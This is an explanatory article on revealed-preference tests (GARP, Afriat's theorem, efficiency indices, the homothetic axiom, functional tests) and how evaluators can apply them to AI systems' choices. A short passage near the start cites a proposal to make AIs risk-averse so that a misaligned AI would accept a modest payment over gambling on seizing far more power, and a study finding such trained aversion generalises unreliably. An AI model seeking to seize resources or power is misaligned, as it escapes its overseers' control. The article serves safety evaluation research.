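# Testing whether an AI system's choices fit a stated utility class: revealed-preference tests and their finite-sample errors

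## What is tested when choices are checked against a utility class?

A revealed-preference test checks whether a finite list of choices could have come from maximising some utility function of a stated kind. A utility function gives every option a number, and an agent maximises it by always taking the available option with the highest number. The economist Paul Samuelson began this line of work in 1938 by proposing that economists could study rational choice from observable behaviour, without measuring utility. Economists have since tested shoppers, hospital patients and schoolchildren this way, and in the last few years researchers have applied the same tests to AI systems, mostly large language models.

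The method suits language models because an evaluator can give a model thousands of invented choice problems at little cost, while people tire after a few dozen. The evaluator needs only the questions and answers, so the method also works for outsiders, most of whom can send prompts to a deployed model but cannot look inside it.

### Why an evaluator might want to know

The simplest reason to test a system's choices against a utility class is to help predict its future choices. If a single utility function accounts for the system's past choices, those choices constrain what it will do at prices or stakes not yet tried. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) point out in *GARP for Kids*, an experiment on children's choices, that people's future behaviour is hard to predict from their choices if those choices are not rational.

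Inconsistent choices can also cost money. Suppose a system will pay a small fee to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. Anyone who notices can repeat the cycle and collect a fee for every swap, which economists call a money pump. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes evaluating AI systems with these tests, cites earlier work showing that language models' intransitive preferences can be exploited this way.

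Developers who train a system to have a certain kind of preference, and rely on it, have to check that the system has it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should make AIs risk-averse about money and computing power, so that a misaligned AI would take a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on seizing far more. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, with utility u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Whether such preferences persist outside the training conditions is an open question. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on low-stakes gambles and then offered it astronomically large ones. Its rate of choosing the safe option rose from 2% to around 70% under the best methods, which they judged too inconsistent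 for a reliable failsafe.

The usual check compares a model's answers with a utility formula. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of a risk-averse character, trained them towards it, and counted how often they picked the best option for an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses the same approach with a different family, constant relative risk aversion, and scores each model against the formula and parameter used to train it.

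Scoring choices against an answer key for one formula is the right check for someone who cares about that formula, but it can mislead about the class. Suppose two agents have constant absolute risk aversion, one with α = 0.01 and the other with α = 0.02. The first finds a coin flip between $100 and nothing exactly as good as a sure payment of about $38, while for the second the figure is about $28. If both can choose between the flip and a sure $33, the first gambles and the second takes the cash. An answer key for α = 0.01 marks the second agent's choice as a mistake, although it fits the class. A low score therefore leaves it unclear whether the system's choices are incoherent or follow a different parameter.

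A *model-free* test specifies neither the parameter nor any formula for utility. ("Model" here means the utility formula, not an AI model.) The evaluator uses only observed choices, and not the system's weights, its activations or what it says about its own tastes. The evaluator still has to know which options each question offered, and has to treat all the answers as coming from one decision-maker. For this reason, Andrews suggests giving a language model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since it is not clear that a model should have the same preferences when playing a grocery shopper as when playing a fund manager.

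### Choices, preferences and classes

Two forms of data are common. *Budget data* record purchases. The evaluator sets an income and a price for each good, and the system picks a bundle (a quantity of every good) that it can afford. *Pairwise choices* record which of two options the system takes. The options can be anything, from sentences to lotteries.

Budget data record points on a *demand function*, the rule that gives the bundle chosen at every price and income. A dataset of fifty purchases gives fifty points, and testing is difficult largely because the whole function is never observed.

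A *preference* is a ranking of options that is complete (it compares any two) and transitive (if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C). A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers, and it *rationalises* a dataset if maximising it would give every observed choice. A *utility class* is a set of preferences that share a stated property. The test is always whether the class contains a preference whose utility function rationalises the data.

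Some utility classes are too broad to test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, that a constant utility function rationalises any choices, because an agent indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. The evaluator has to exclude such functions. For budget data, the usual way is to require that utility be increasing, so that more of every good is always better.

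Choices that fit a wide utility class may not fit a narrower one, and sometimes a single choice is enough to show this. The survey gives an example in which two states of the world are equally likely and the agent buys claims that pay out in one state or the other. A unit of money in state 1 costs 2, and a unit in state 2 costs 1. With 2 to spend, the agent buys one unit in state 1. Some increasing utility function explains this, since the agent may just care a lot about state 1. But no utility function that respects the odds explains it, because the same money would have bought two units in state 2, double the payout at the same odds. An evaluator who tests a model's attitude to risk will usually want the narrower class, and has to specify it before the test.

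### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The best-known exact condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which is for budget data and increasing utility.

In question t, the system faces prices pₜ and buys bundle xₜ, spending pₜ·xₜ. If another observed bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), the system could have bought xₛ but chose xₜ. Any utility function that rationalises the data must then rank xₜ at least as high as xₛ, and economists say that xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ. If xₛ would have cost strictly less, xₜ must rank strictly higher, because the system could have bought xₛ plus a little more of everything, which an increasing utility function ranks above xₛ.

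Data violate GARP if there is a chain of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next, whose last bundle is *strictly* revealed preferred to the first. A maximiser of increasing utility never violates GARP, because utility could not rise anywhere along such a chain, yet the last bundle would need higher utility than the first.

The surprising part is the converse, which S. N. Afriat proved in 1967. If the data satisfy GARP, an increasing utility function that rationalises them exists. Afriat's theorem also gives a way to find one. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every question, such that for all s and t

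uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

These are the Afriat inequalities. The number uₜ can be read as the utility of bundle xₜ, and λₜ as the extra utility from one more unit of income in question t. Such numbers give a utility function in which the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all t. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ has utility exactly uₜ. For any other bundle x that was affordable in question t, pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so its utility is at most uₜ. The system's choice was therefore optimal in every question, which means that this utility function rationalises the choices.

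The utility function built this way is continuous and concave as well as increasing. Concave means that the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is at least the same weighted average of their utilities. So no finite set of choices from linear budgets can show that a system maximises an increasing utility function but not a concave one.

### An example that fails

Suppose a system has an income of 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. At prices (2, 1) it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs 10, but the other bundle would have cost only 8 at the same prices, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. This violates GARP, so no increasing utility function can have produced both purchases.

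The Afriat inequalities give the same answer. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

A trader can profit from the violation. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the system for 10 at prices (2, 1). The trader then buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to the system for 10 at prices (1, 2). The total profit is 4.

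The data pass if the purchases change slightly. Suppose the system buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 11 in the other question, which is over budget, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives a utility function that rates the two bundles equally. Changing u₂ to 0.5 also satisfies them, but gives a function that rates (3, 4) higher. A pass therefore does not always determine how the system ranks even the two bundles it bought.

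Comparing purchases two at a time is enough to find any violation when there are two goods, but not when there are three or more, as the following made-up data show. In each question, the system spends its whole income of 30 on ten units of a single good.

| Prices of A, B, C | Bought | Cost of ten A | Cost of ten B | Cost of ten C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 4 | ten A | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 4, 3, 2 | ten B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
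| 2, 4, 3 | ten C | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The three rows together are inconsistent because they rank A above B, B above C and C above A. No two rows contradict each other. For example, the system took A when B was cheaper, but when it took B, A was too expensive.

Warshall's algorithm finds such chains using a grid with one row and one column per question. The entry in row t, column s starts as 1 if xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ. For each question k in turn, the algorithm copies all the 1s of row k into every row that has a 1 in column k. The finished grid, called the transitive closure, includes the indirect comparisons too. The data violate GARP if some row t now has a 1 in column s although the system bought xₛ when xₜ was strictly cheaper. In the table, row A gets a 1 in column C by way of B, and the system bought C when A would have cost 20 out of 30, so the data violate GARP. The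 work grows with the cube of the number of questions, so a thousand purchases take about a billion elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

### How badly the data fail

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. Varian (1990) noted in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* that when data only narrowly fail, one may not want to reject maximisation. Economists therefore usually report a measure of how severe the failure is.

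The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also due to Afriat. It scales every budget down to a fraction e of its size when determining what the system could have afforded. As e falls, fewer comparisons remain, and eventually the circles disappear. The CCEI is the largest e, at most 1, at which GARP holds (more precisely, the supremum of such values). In the two-purchase example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10 both times. Both strict comparisons hold at any e above 0.8 and neither holds at 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. This can be read as the system wasting up to a fifth of its income.

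Varian reanalysed the purchases of 38 hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. Over seven weeks of large price changes, nine patients violated GARP. Eight of them had an index above 0.9, and the other had 0.81. In Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment, seven-year-olds averaged 0.93, while simulated choosers that picked uniformly at random averaged about 0.65. The index depends on the budgets offered, so values from different experiments are not directly comparable.

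The CCEI can miss a GARP violation that depends on an exact tie in cost. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, give an example of a consumer with an income of 12. The consumer buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1), when (2, 5) would have cost 9, and buys (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), when (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the tie and therefore the violation, so the CCEI is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every index for this class either misses some violations or jumps when the data change very slightly, because datasets that pass can come arbitrarily close to one that fails.

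For tests on AI systems, Andrews's practical solution is to have the evaluator draw the prices at random from a continuous distribution, independently for each question, so that exact ties have probability zero. The CCEI then equals 1 exactly when GARP holds, provided the system spends its whole income and answers each question without regard to the others. Most of these conditions are easy to arrange because the evaluator chooses the prices.

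The *Houtman–Maks index* is the size of the largest subset of the choices that passes the test. It is 1 for the two purchases above and 2 for the three in the table. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, treated the observations as points and the comparisons as arrows, then looked for the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no circle of arrows. They used a slightly stricter axiom than GARP, but the same idea works for any exact test. Conventions differ. Chen and colleagues count the choices that must be removed, while *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) divides the number that remain by the total.

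The two indices can disagree sharply. A system that makes one very large error in a hundred purchases may have a Houtman–Maks index of 99 but a very low CCEI. If a system makes many tiny errors, its CCEI may be 0.99 even though the Houtman–Maks approach discards much of its data. Varian objected that this approach discards an observation however small the violation.

Computing the Houtman–Maks index is also NP-hard, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, so no known algorithm is fast on every large dataset. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true one. The same paper gives a fast exact algorithm for the CCEI.

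### Pairwise choices

The test is simpler when the options have no prices or quantities. Each answer is read as a strict preference, because if ties were allowed, a constant utility function would again explain every answer. If we draw an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one for each answer, a utility function rationalises the answers exactly when the arrows contain no cycle.

A cycle rules out a utility function, since an option would need a higher number than itself. If there is no cycle, we can construct a utility function. We start at any option and keep moving to one that beat it. We can never return to an earlier option, so with finitely many options we must stop at one that nothing beat. We give that option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using a lower number each time. The resulting numbers form a utility function that agrees with every answer.

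What the test can detect depends on which pairs the evaluator asks about. If ten options are compared in a chain, A with B, B with C and so on, the nine answers cannot form a cycle. Cycles become possible if the evaluator asks about all 45 pairs. If the options have structure, as lotteries do, a utility class can require much more than the absence of cycles. Betweenness, for example, requires a probability mixture of two lotteries to rank between them.

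### What an exact test settles

GARP and the cycle test are both *exact tests*, meaning that they reject a dataset if and only if no member of the class rationalises it. Andrews argues that this "if and only if" property makes such tests attractive for AI. Many benchmarks check a few selected symptoms of irrationality, and a system that passes them may still fail another check on the same answers. If the data pass an exact test, some utility function in the class would have produced the same answers, so any further test that rejected them would also reject a member of the class. In the table above, for example, checking two rows at a time finds no violation, although no increasing utility function fits the data.

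So an exact test uses all the information the data contain about membership in the class, though that may be very little. Any single purchase passes GARP. Any number of purchases from budgets nested one inside the next also passes if the system always spends its full income, because no later choice can then contradict an earlier one. Andrews also states that coherence does not guarantee good behaviour, since a system may pass every test of this sort while maximising something terrible.

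A test can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is the rejection of a system that belongs to the class, and the *size* of the test is the largest probability of this error over all members. A *false acceptance* is the failure to reject a system outside the class. The *power* of the test against such a system is the probability of rejecting it, so the probability of false acceptance is one minus the power. Both error probabilities depend on the *sampling distribution*, the probability distribution from which the evaluator draws the questions. No finite test can reliably detect systems that are only slightly outside the class, so a realistic requirement is for power only against systems at least some *margin* ε away from it.

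If a system in the class answers without noise, an exact test has size zero, because the system's own utility function rationalises whatever it chooses. The test's power can still be low. If a system chooses by tossing a coin for each of the three pairs of three options, there are eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of them are cycles, so the test rejects this system only a quarter of the time. GARP can also have low power on real consumption data. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) pairs actual Hungarian consumption figures with random prices and finds that GARP still often holds.

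A failure can therefore refute membership in the class, while a pass shows only that these data do not refute it. Harbaugh and colleagues found that 26% of their seven-year-olds and 62% of their eleven-year-olds made eleven choices between bundles of crisps and juice without a violation. They warned against concluding that only 26% of the younger group can choose rationally, and added that children who passed might well fail a more rigorous test.

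The refutation also assumes that the system's preferences stayed fixed, that it made no mistakes, and that the evaluator described the options correctly. The last of these is easy to get wrong with language models, which often answer in whole numbers. Dziewulski and colleagues describe an agent that buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3), with just enough money each time for the more expensive good. These purchases violate GARP. But if the goods come only in whole units, an agent that wants as many items as possible could have made both purchases, because it could never afford more than one item. This objection doesn't apply to the two-purchase example with (2, 4) and (4, 2), because the 2 left over would have bought another whole unit.

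Subjects can also pass because they know the test. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics faculty and graduate students as their adult benchmark. Most of them spent everything on one good and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep them consistent with GARP, which they put ahead of getting the snacks they preferred.

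## How can finite data show that choices are not homothetic?

A preference over bundles is *homothetic* if scaling both options by the same factor never changes their ranking. If an agent with such a preference prefers three apples and one pear to one apple and two pears, it also prefers thirty apples and ten pears to ten apples and twenty pears.

At fixed prices, a homothetic agent spends the same share of its income on each good, whatever its income. Suppose its best purchase with an income of 10 is (2, 4). The bundles it can afford with 100 are ten times those it can afford with 10, so its best purchase becomes (20, 40). The shares can change only if several bundles are equally good, because the agent may then pick different ones at different incomes.

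An evaluator who knows that a system's preferences are homothetic can predict its choices at large budgets from its choices at small ones. But homotheticity is a strong assumption, and Paul Samuelson often called models with assumptions this strong "Santa Claus economics" (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2017, *Homothetic Efficiency*). Households usually spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. This cannot happen under homothetic preferences if the best purchase is unique.

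For choices under risk, homotheticity separates two common families of utility function. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, has no other wealth, and buys claims that each pay out in one of two equally likely states. If it has constant relative risk aversion, prices alone determine the *ratio* between the two payouts it buys, so its preference is homothetic. If it has constant absolute risk aversion, the family that Forethought recommends for AIs, prices alone determine the *difference* between the payouts (as long as it buys some of both), so its preference is not homothetic. Data that refute homotheticity therefore rule out constant relative risk aversion for such an agent, whatever the parameter value.

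### The homothetic axiom

The exact test for budget data comes from Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, and economists call it the homothetic axiom of revealed preference, or HARP. The evaluator first divides the prices in each question by the income, so that every chosen bundle costs exactly 1. The cross-cost pₜ·xₛ is then the cost of bundle xₛ in question t, as a multiple of the budget. HARP requires that for any list of different purchases, numbered 1 to k,

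(p₁·x₂)(p₂·x₃)…(pₖ·x₁) ≥ 1.

In words, the product of the cross-costs around every cycle must be at least 1.

To see why a homothetic agent obeys this, choose a utility function for it that doubles whenever the bundle doubles, and let Uₜ be the utility of xₜ. In question t the agent could have bought a copy of xₛ, scaled to fit the budget. That copy is xₛ divided by pₜ·xₛ, so its utility is Uₛ/(pₜ·xₛ). The agent bought xₜ instead, which means that

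Uₛ ≤ Uₜ (pₜ·xₛ).

Multiplying these inequalities around a cycle puts every U on both sides once. They cancel, and HARP remains.

Varian also proved the converse, that if the data satisfy HARP, some positive numbers Uₜ satisfy all these inequalities. Assigning each bundle x the smallest value of Uₜ(pₜ·x) over all t then gives a homothetic utility function that rationalises the data. The inequalities are a special case of Afriat's, with λₜ (the extra utility from one more unit of income) equal to Uₜ. Under homotheticity, utility can be made proportional to income, and since every income is now 1, one more unit adds Uₜ.

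### A violation that GARP misses

In the earlier two-purchase example, the system bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), with an income of 10 each time. Those purchases violate GARP. Now suppose the second income is 1 and the system buys (0.4, 0.2), a tenth of its original second purchase.

GARP now holds. In the first question the system chose (2, 4) when it could have bought (0.4, 0.2), so it ranks (2, 4) higher. In the second question (2, 4) would have cost 8, far more than the system had, so its choice there doesn't contradict that ranking.

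The purchases still violate HARP. Dividing by income gives prices of (0.1, 0.2) in the first question and (2, 1) in the second. The second bundle would have cost 0.08 of the first budget, and the first bundle would have cost 8 times the second budget. The product is 0.08 × 8 = 0.64, which is below 1, so no homothetic utility function rationalises the purchases. The product is the same as before because shrinking the second budget and purchase to a tenth divided one cross-cost by ten and multiplied the other by ten. A homothetic agent that buys (0.4, 0.2) with 1 would also be willing to buy (4, 2) with 10 at the same prices, which restores the original contradiction.

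The smaller budget here lies inside the larger one, so the choices could not violate GARP. They can still violate HARP because it depends only on relative prices, not on the size of the budgets. HARP is also stricter on data that already violate GARP. In the earlier table of three purchases (ten A, ten B and ten C), no two rows violate GARP, but any two violate HARP, with a product of 2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9.

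Raising income at fixed prices can never produce a violation of HARP, even if the budget shares change. Take the agent with constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.01, and suppose a unit of money costs 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With an income of 300, the agent buys about 146 units in the first state and 77 in the second. With 3,000, it buys about 1,046 and 977. The share it spends on the first state falls from 49% to 35%, but the cross-costs are 10 and 0.1, and their product is exactly 1. A homothetic agent indifferent between all bundles of equal cost at these prices could have made both purchases.

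The evaluator therefore has to change relative prices as well. If the price in the second state rises to 3 when the income rises to 3,000, the same agent buys about 832 and 723, and the product falls to about 0.95. Functional tests can use income changes alone because they assume a single best bundle at every budget.

### Searching every cycle at once

The number of cycles grows so quickly with the number of purchases that checking them one by one is feasible only in tiny datasets. Afriat's 1972 test of homotheticity needed exponentially many inequalities, and Varian replaced it with a search for a negative cycle in a graph (Smeulders 2015, *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*).

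Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so HARP requires that no cycle has a negative sum. *Revealed Preference Test and Shortest Path Problem* (Shiozawa, 2016) treats this as a route-finding problem. Each purchase is a point, and an arrow leads from every point t to every other point s, with length log(pₜ·xₛ), which can be negative. If some cycle has a negative total length, each extra trip round it shortens the route, so there is no shortest route. Otherwise, shortest routes exist, and their lengths give the logarithms of the utilities.

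A standard algorithm for the problem works as follows.

1. Divide the prices in each question by the income.
2. Draw a grid with one row and one column per purchase, and write log(pₜ·xₛ) in row t, column s. The diagonal entries are all log 1 = 0.
3. Take each purchase k in turn. For every row t and column s, add the entry in row t, column k to the entry in row k, column s. If the sum is smaller than the entry in row t, column s, replace that entry with the sum.
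4. If any diagonal entry is now negative, the data violate HARP.
5. Otherwise, a homothetic utility function rationalises the data. To get Uₜ for each purchase, take the exponential of the entry in row 1, column t.

This is Warshall's algorithm from the GARP test with lengths in place of 1s, and the number of steps again grows with the cube of the number of purchases. In the shrunken example, the two entries off the diagonal are log 0.08 ≈ −2.53 and log 8 ≈ 2.08. Their sum, about −0.45, appears on the diagonal, and the data fail because it is negative. Questions with the same relative prices give sums of exactly zero, which rounding can make slightly negative, so a program should ignore negative values that small.

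When the data pass, the evaluator can also use the finished grid for prediction. Scaling xₜ by the exponential of the entry in row t, column s gives a bundle that must rank at least as high as xₛ. Vicki Knoblauch showed in 1993 how to recover preferences from these scaling factors, and Heufer and Hjertstrand (2018), in *Homothetic Preferences Revealed*, extended her method to data with small violations. For example, the earlier purchases that passed GARP were (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), each with an income of 10. Both cross-costs are 1.1, so the purchases also pass HARP. If the system is homothetic, it must rank (4.4, 3.3) at least as high as (3, 4), though GARP alone implies no ranking of that pair.

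Heufer (2012), in *Testing revealed preferences for homotheticity with two-good experiments*, proved that with two goods it is enough to check every pair of purchases, without searching for longer cycles. Multiplying out the product for a pair gives a simpler rule. If the relative price of good 1 is higher in one question than in another, the ratio of good 1 to good 2 that the system buys must not also be higher. In the two-purchase example, the relative price of good 1 and the ratio both rise from 1/2 to 2, which violates the rule at any income.

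With three goods, checking only pairs of purchases can miss a violation. If we change every price of 4 to 5 in the table of three purchases, each pair has a product of 2/3 × 5/3 = 10/9 and passes. The cycle through all three purchases still has a product of 8/27, which is less than 1, so the data fail the test.

### Pairwise choices

HARP needs prices, which pairwise choices don't have. *A Functional Approach to Revealed Preference* (Freer and Martinelli, 2018) presents a method that works for both price data and pairwise choices. The evaluator takes the observed comparisons, adds every comparison they would imply if the preferences belonged to the class, and looks for a contradiction.

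If a system with homothetic preferences ranks x above y, it must also rank 2x above 2y, and the same holds for every other positive factor. By transitivity, chains of these comparisons imply further ones. Freer and Martinelli call the full set the *homothetic closure*. For increasing utility, the evaluator also adds the assumption that more of everything is better. A complete homothetic ranking agrees with the system's answers exactly when nothing in the closure reverses a strict comparison.

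Suppose a system chooses (3, 1) over (1, 2), and later (2, 4) over (6, 2). The four options are all different, so the two choices contain no cycle, and an ordinary utility function fits them. But a homothetic preference keeps the same order when both options are doubled, so one that ranks (3, 1) above (1, 2) must also rank (6, 2) above (2, 4). The second choice is the reverse, so no homothetic preference fits both choices if each is read as a strict preference.

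The closure is infinite, but a computer does not have to list it, because all multiples of a bundle lie in one direction and only size matters within a direction. Let (3, 1) and (1, 2) each have size 1 in their directions. The system first chose one direction over the other with both bundles at size 1, then made the opposite choice with both at size 2. For each answer, we divide the size of the chosen bundle by the size of the rejected one. If the choices are homothetic, the product of these ratios around any cycle of directions must be greater than 1. Here it is 1 × 1 = 1, so the two answers cannot both come from homothetic preferences.

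If the second answer had instead been (2, 4) over (3, 1), the ratio and the product would both have been 2. A homothetic agent that values (3, 1) one and a half times as much as (1, 2) would give both answers. The shortest-path algorithm works here too, with one point per direction and the logarithms of these ratios as lengths. It needs extra arrows for comparisons that hold because one bundle has at least as much of everything as another. A cycle of observed choices whose lengths add up to exactly zero now also counts as a violation.

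A badly chosen set of questions can prevent this test from detecting any failure specific to homotheticity. Suppose every option divides ten units between two goods, such as (3, 7) or (6, 4). No option is then a multiple of another, and none has more of both goods than another. Any answers without a cycle fit some homothetic utility function, because we can rank the options as the answers require and give them values so close together that more of both goods is still better. The test can therefore detect only cycles, which would refute every utility function. If the evaluator also uses each option in only one question, cycles are impossible and the system passes whatever it answers.

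An evaluator can test homotheticity by asking the same comparison at several sizes, such as (3, 7) against (6, 4) and then (300, 700) against (600, 400). If the system's preference reverses between the two sizes, those two answers show that its choices are not homothetic.

### Homothetic efficiency and random choice

Real consumption data rarely satisfy HARP. Heufer and Hjertstrand cite two studies in which every observation violated it. To measure how far data depart from HARP, they introduced the *homothetic efficiency index*, a counterpart of the CCEI. It is the largest e, at most 1, for which every cycle of k purchases has a product of at least eᵏ.

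Both versions of the two-purchase example have a product of 0.64, so their index is √0.64 = 0.8. The CCEI is also 0.8 for the original version, but it is 1 for the shrunken one, which satisfies GARP. Taking the root prevents repetition from lowering the score. If the system makes both purchases a second time, it is no less efficient than before, but the cycle through all four purchases has a product of about 0.41. The fourth root of that product is still 0.8.

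The homothetic index is never higher than the CCEI, and the gap between them, divided by the CCEI, measures how much of the failure is due to homotheticity in particular. The gap is zero in the original example, where no increasing utility function, homothetic or not, fits the purchases, and 0.2 in the shrunken example. Cherchye and colleagues showed that the homothetic index can be computed in time that grows only with the cube of the number of purchases, whereas the Houtman–Maks index is as hard to approximate for HARP as for GARP.

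Heufer and Hjertstrand applied their index to a survey of 3,134 Spanish households, with up to eight quarters of spending for each. They also applied it to a laboratory experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, in which each subject divided money with an anonymous partner on 50 different budgets. The "prices" were how much the partner received for each unit of money the subject gave up.

They simulated choosers that picked uniformly at random from the same budgets and counted how many failed, to see how well the tests detect random choice. They then repeated this with an allowance for inefficiency, so that a simulated chooser failed only if it did worse than the real household or subject whose budgets it faced. The table gives the average share of random choosers that failed.

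| Data | Test | No allowance | With allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish households | GARP | 9% | 9% |
| Spanish households | HARP | 99.97% | 63% |
| Sharing experiment | GARP | 100% | 97% |
| Sharing experiment | HARP | 100% | 98% |

GARP hardly ever rejects random choice on the household budgets because prices in such surveys change little while incomes grow, which leaves many budgets nested. HARP, which does not depend on income, rejects nearly all the random choosers.

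Even this tiny allowance greatly weakens the HARP test. The households' average homothetic index was 0.992, so the typical allowance was under 1%. But when relative prices barely change, the HARP products are close to 1 whatever a household buys, and many random choosers score almost as well. For a quarter of the households, the test with the allowance rejected at most 36% of random choosers. So a score of 0.99 is hard to interpret without knowing how random choosers would score on the same budgets.

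Random choices are also easy to detect. The agent with constant absolute risk aversion above, whose two purchases had a product of about 0.95, is perfectly consistent but not homothetic. Its index is about 0.98, so an evaluator who accepted any score above 0.95, a cut-off that Varian once suggested for the CCEI, would accept it as homothetic on those two questions.

Heufer and Hjertstrand weighed fit against strictness by subtracting the pass rate of random choosers from that of real ones. For the households, this difference reached an average of 0.22 for homothetic utility with an allowance of half a percent, while for GARP it stayed close to zero at every allowance. In the sharing experiment, GARP, which permits a wider class of utility, did slightly better. It already rejected every random chooser on the 50 varied budgets, so the stricter homothetic test could not reject more, and many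 subjects were not close to homothetic. The subjects' homothetic index averaged 0.83, against an average CCEI of 0.90.

Heufer and Hjertstrand suggest that people may share differently at different levels of wealth, and wealth varied far more in the experiment than in the survey. The Spanish households' incomes changed little from quarter to quarter, so their near-homothetic spending is weak evidence about what they would buy with ten times as much money.

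## How do functional tests work, and what do they assume?

A functional test starts from an equation that holds for every demand function the utility class can produce. The evaluator fits a smooth demand function to the observed purchases and measures how far it is from satisfying the equation. Economists have known such equations since Eugen Slutsky's work in 1915, but the equations describe a complete demand function. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) adapts them to finite data and bounds the probability of each kind of error.

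The main advantage of functional tests is speed. For some classes, every known exact test is too slow on large datasets, while the equation is easy to check. The drawback is some risk of rejecting a system that belongs to the class.

### From an equation to a score

A system's demand function x(p, I) gives the bundle it buys at prices p with income I. A *functional restriction* R assigns each demand function a score that is zero exactly when the function belongs to the class.

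Economists call two goods, such as printers and ink, gross complements if a rise in the price of one never raises demand for the other. To score a demand function, we find how fast demand for ink changes as the price of printers rises, replace any negative rate with zero, and average over all budgets. The score is zero if a higher printer price never raises demand for ink, and positive otherwise.

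The theory also needs a distance between demand functions, defined as the average gap between the bundles they give when budgets are drawn from the sampling distribution. A system is outside the margin ε if it is more than ε from every member of the class.

### Why a fitted function is close to the true one

An analyst can infer nothing from finite data about demand at unobserved budgets unless demand changes gradually. Gauthier and colleagues therefore assume that demand is *Lipschitz* with a constant L that the analyst knows, so if prices and income move by a distance d, the chosen bundle moves by at most L × d.

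Suppose L is 2 and the evaluator has observed a purchase at a budget 0.05 away from the one of interest. The fitted and true demand functions agree at the observed budget, and each can change by at most 0.1 between the two budgets, so they differ by at most 0.2 at the budget of interest. As the evaluator draws more budgets at random, most of the range comes to lie close to an observed budget, and the average gap between the two functions shrinks.

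For any accuracy η and probability δ, there is therefore a number of questions n(η, δ) after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* Lipschitz function that matches all the purchases is within η of the true demand function. Computer scientists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The probability comes entirely from the random draw of questions, since the system is assumed to answer without noise.

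### Algorithm 1 and its guarantee

A small distance between demand functions is useful only if it means a small difference in score. The first of the paper's two conditions on R, *uniform continuity*, ensures this. If two demand functions are within η of each other, their scores differ by less than γ(η), where γ(η) shrinks to zero as η does. The same γ must apply to every pair of functions.

The second condition, *regularity*, ensures that a system far from the class gets a noticeably large score. Any demand function at least ε away from the class must score at least λ(ε), a positive number.

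The test, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, then works as follows.

1. Choose the margin ε and the error probability δ.
2. Choose an accuracy η small enough that 2γ(η) is less than λ(ε).
3. Draw n(η, δ) budgets independently from the sampling distribution and record what the system buys.
4. Fit any demand function with Lipschitz constant L that matches every purchase.
5. Compute the fitted function's score, and reject the system if it is above γ(η).

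Theorem 4.1 states that the test has a false rejection probability of at most δ, and power of at least 1 − δ against any system at least ε away from the class.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function is within η of the true one, so their scores differ by less than γ(η). If the system belongs to the class, its true score is zero, so its fitted score is below γ(η) and the test does not reject. If the system is at least ε from the class, its true score is at least λ(ε), so its fitted score is above λ(ε) − γ(η). By step 2, this is more than γ(η), so the test rejects. For example, if γ(η) is 0.2 and λ(ε) is 0.5, the fitted score is below 0.2 for a member of the class and above 0.3 for a system at least ε from the class.

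The argument fails if either condition fails. Suppose R is 0 for members of the class and 1 for everything else. This restriction is regular but not continuous. Even when the system is a member, a smooth curve through a finite number of its purchases will almost always fall slightly outside the class. The curve then scores 1, so the test rejects nearly every system, including members.

A restriction can be continuous at every member of the class and still give scores of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to a series of systems that are all far from the class. None of these scores is zero, but any positive threshold the evaluator sets will be above some of them, so no single sample size can guarantee power against all of these systems.

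### What tolerating false rejections buys

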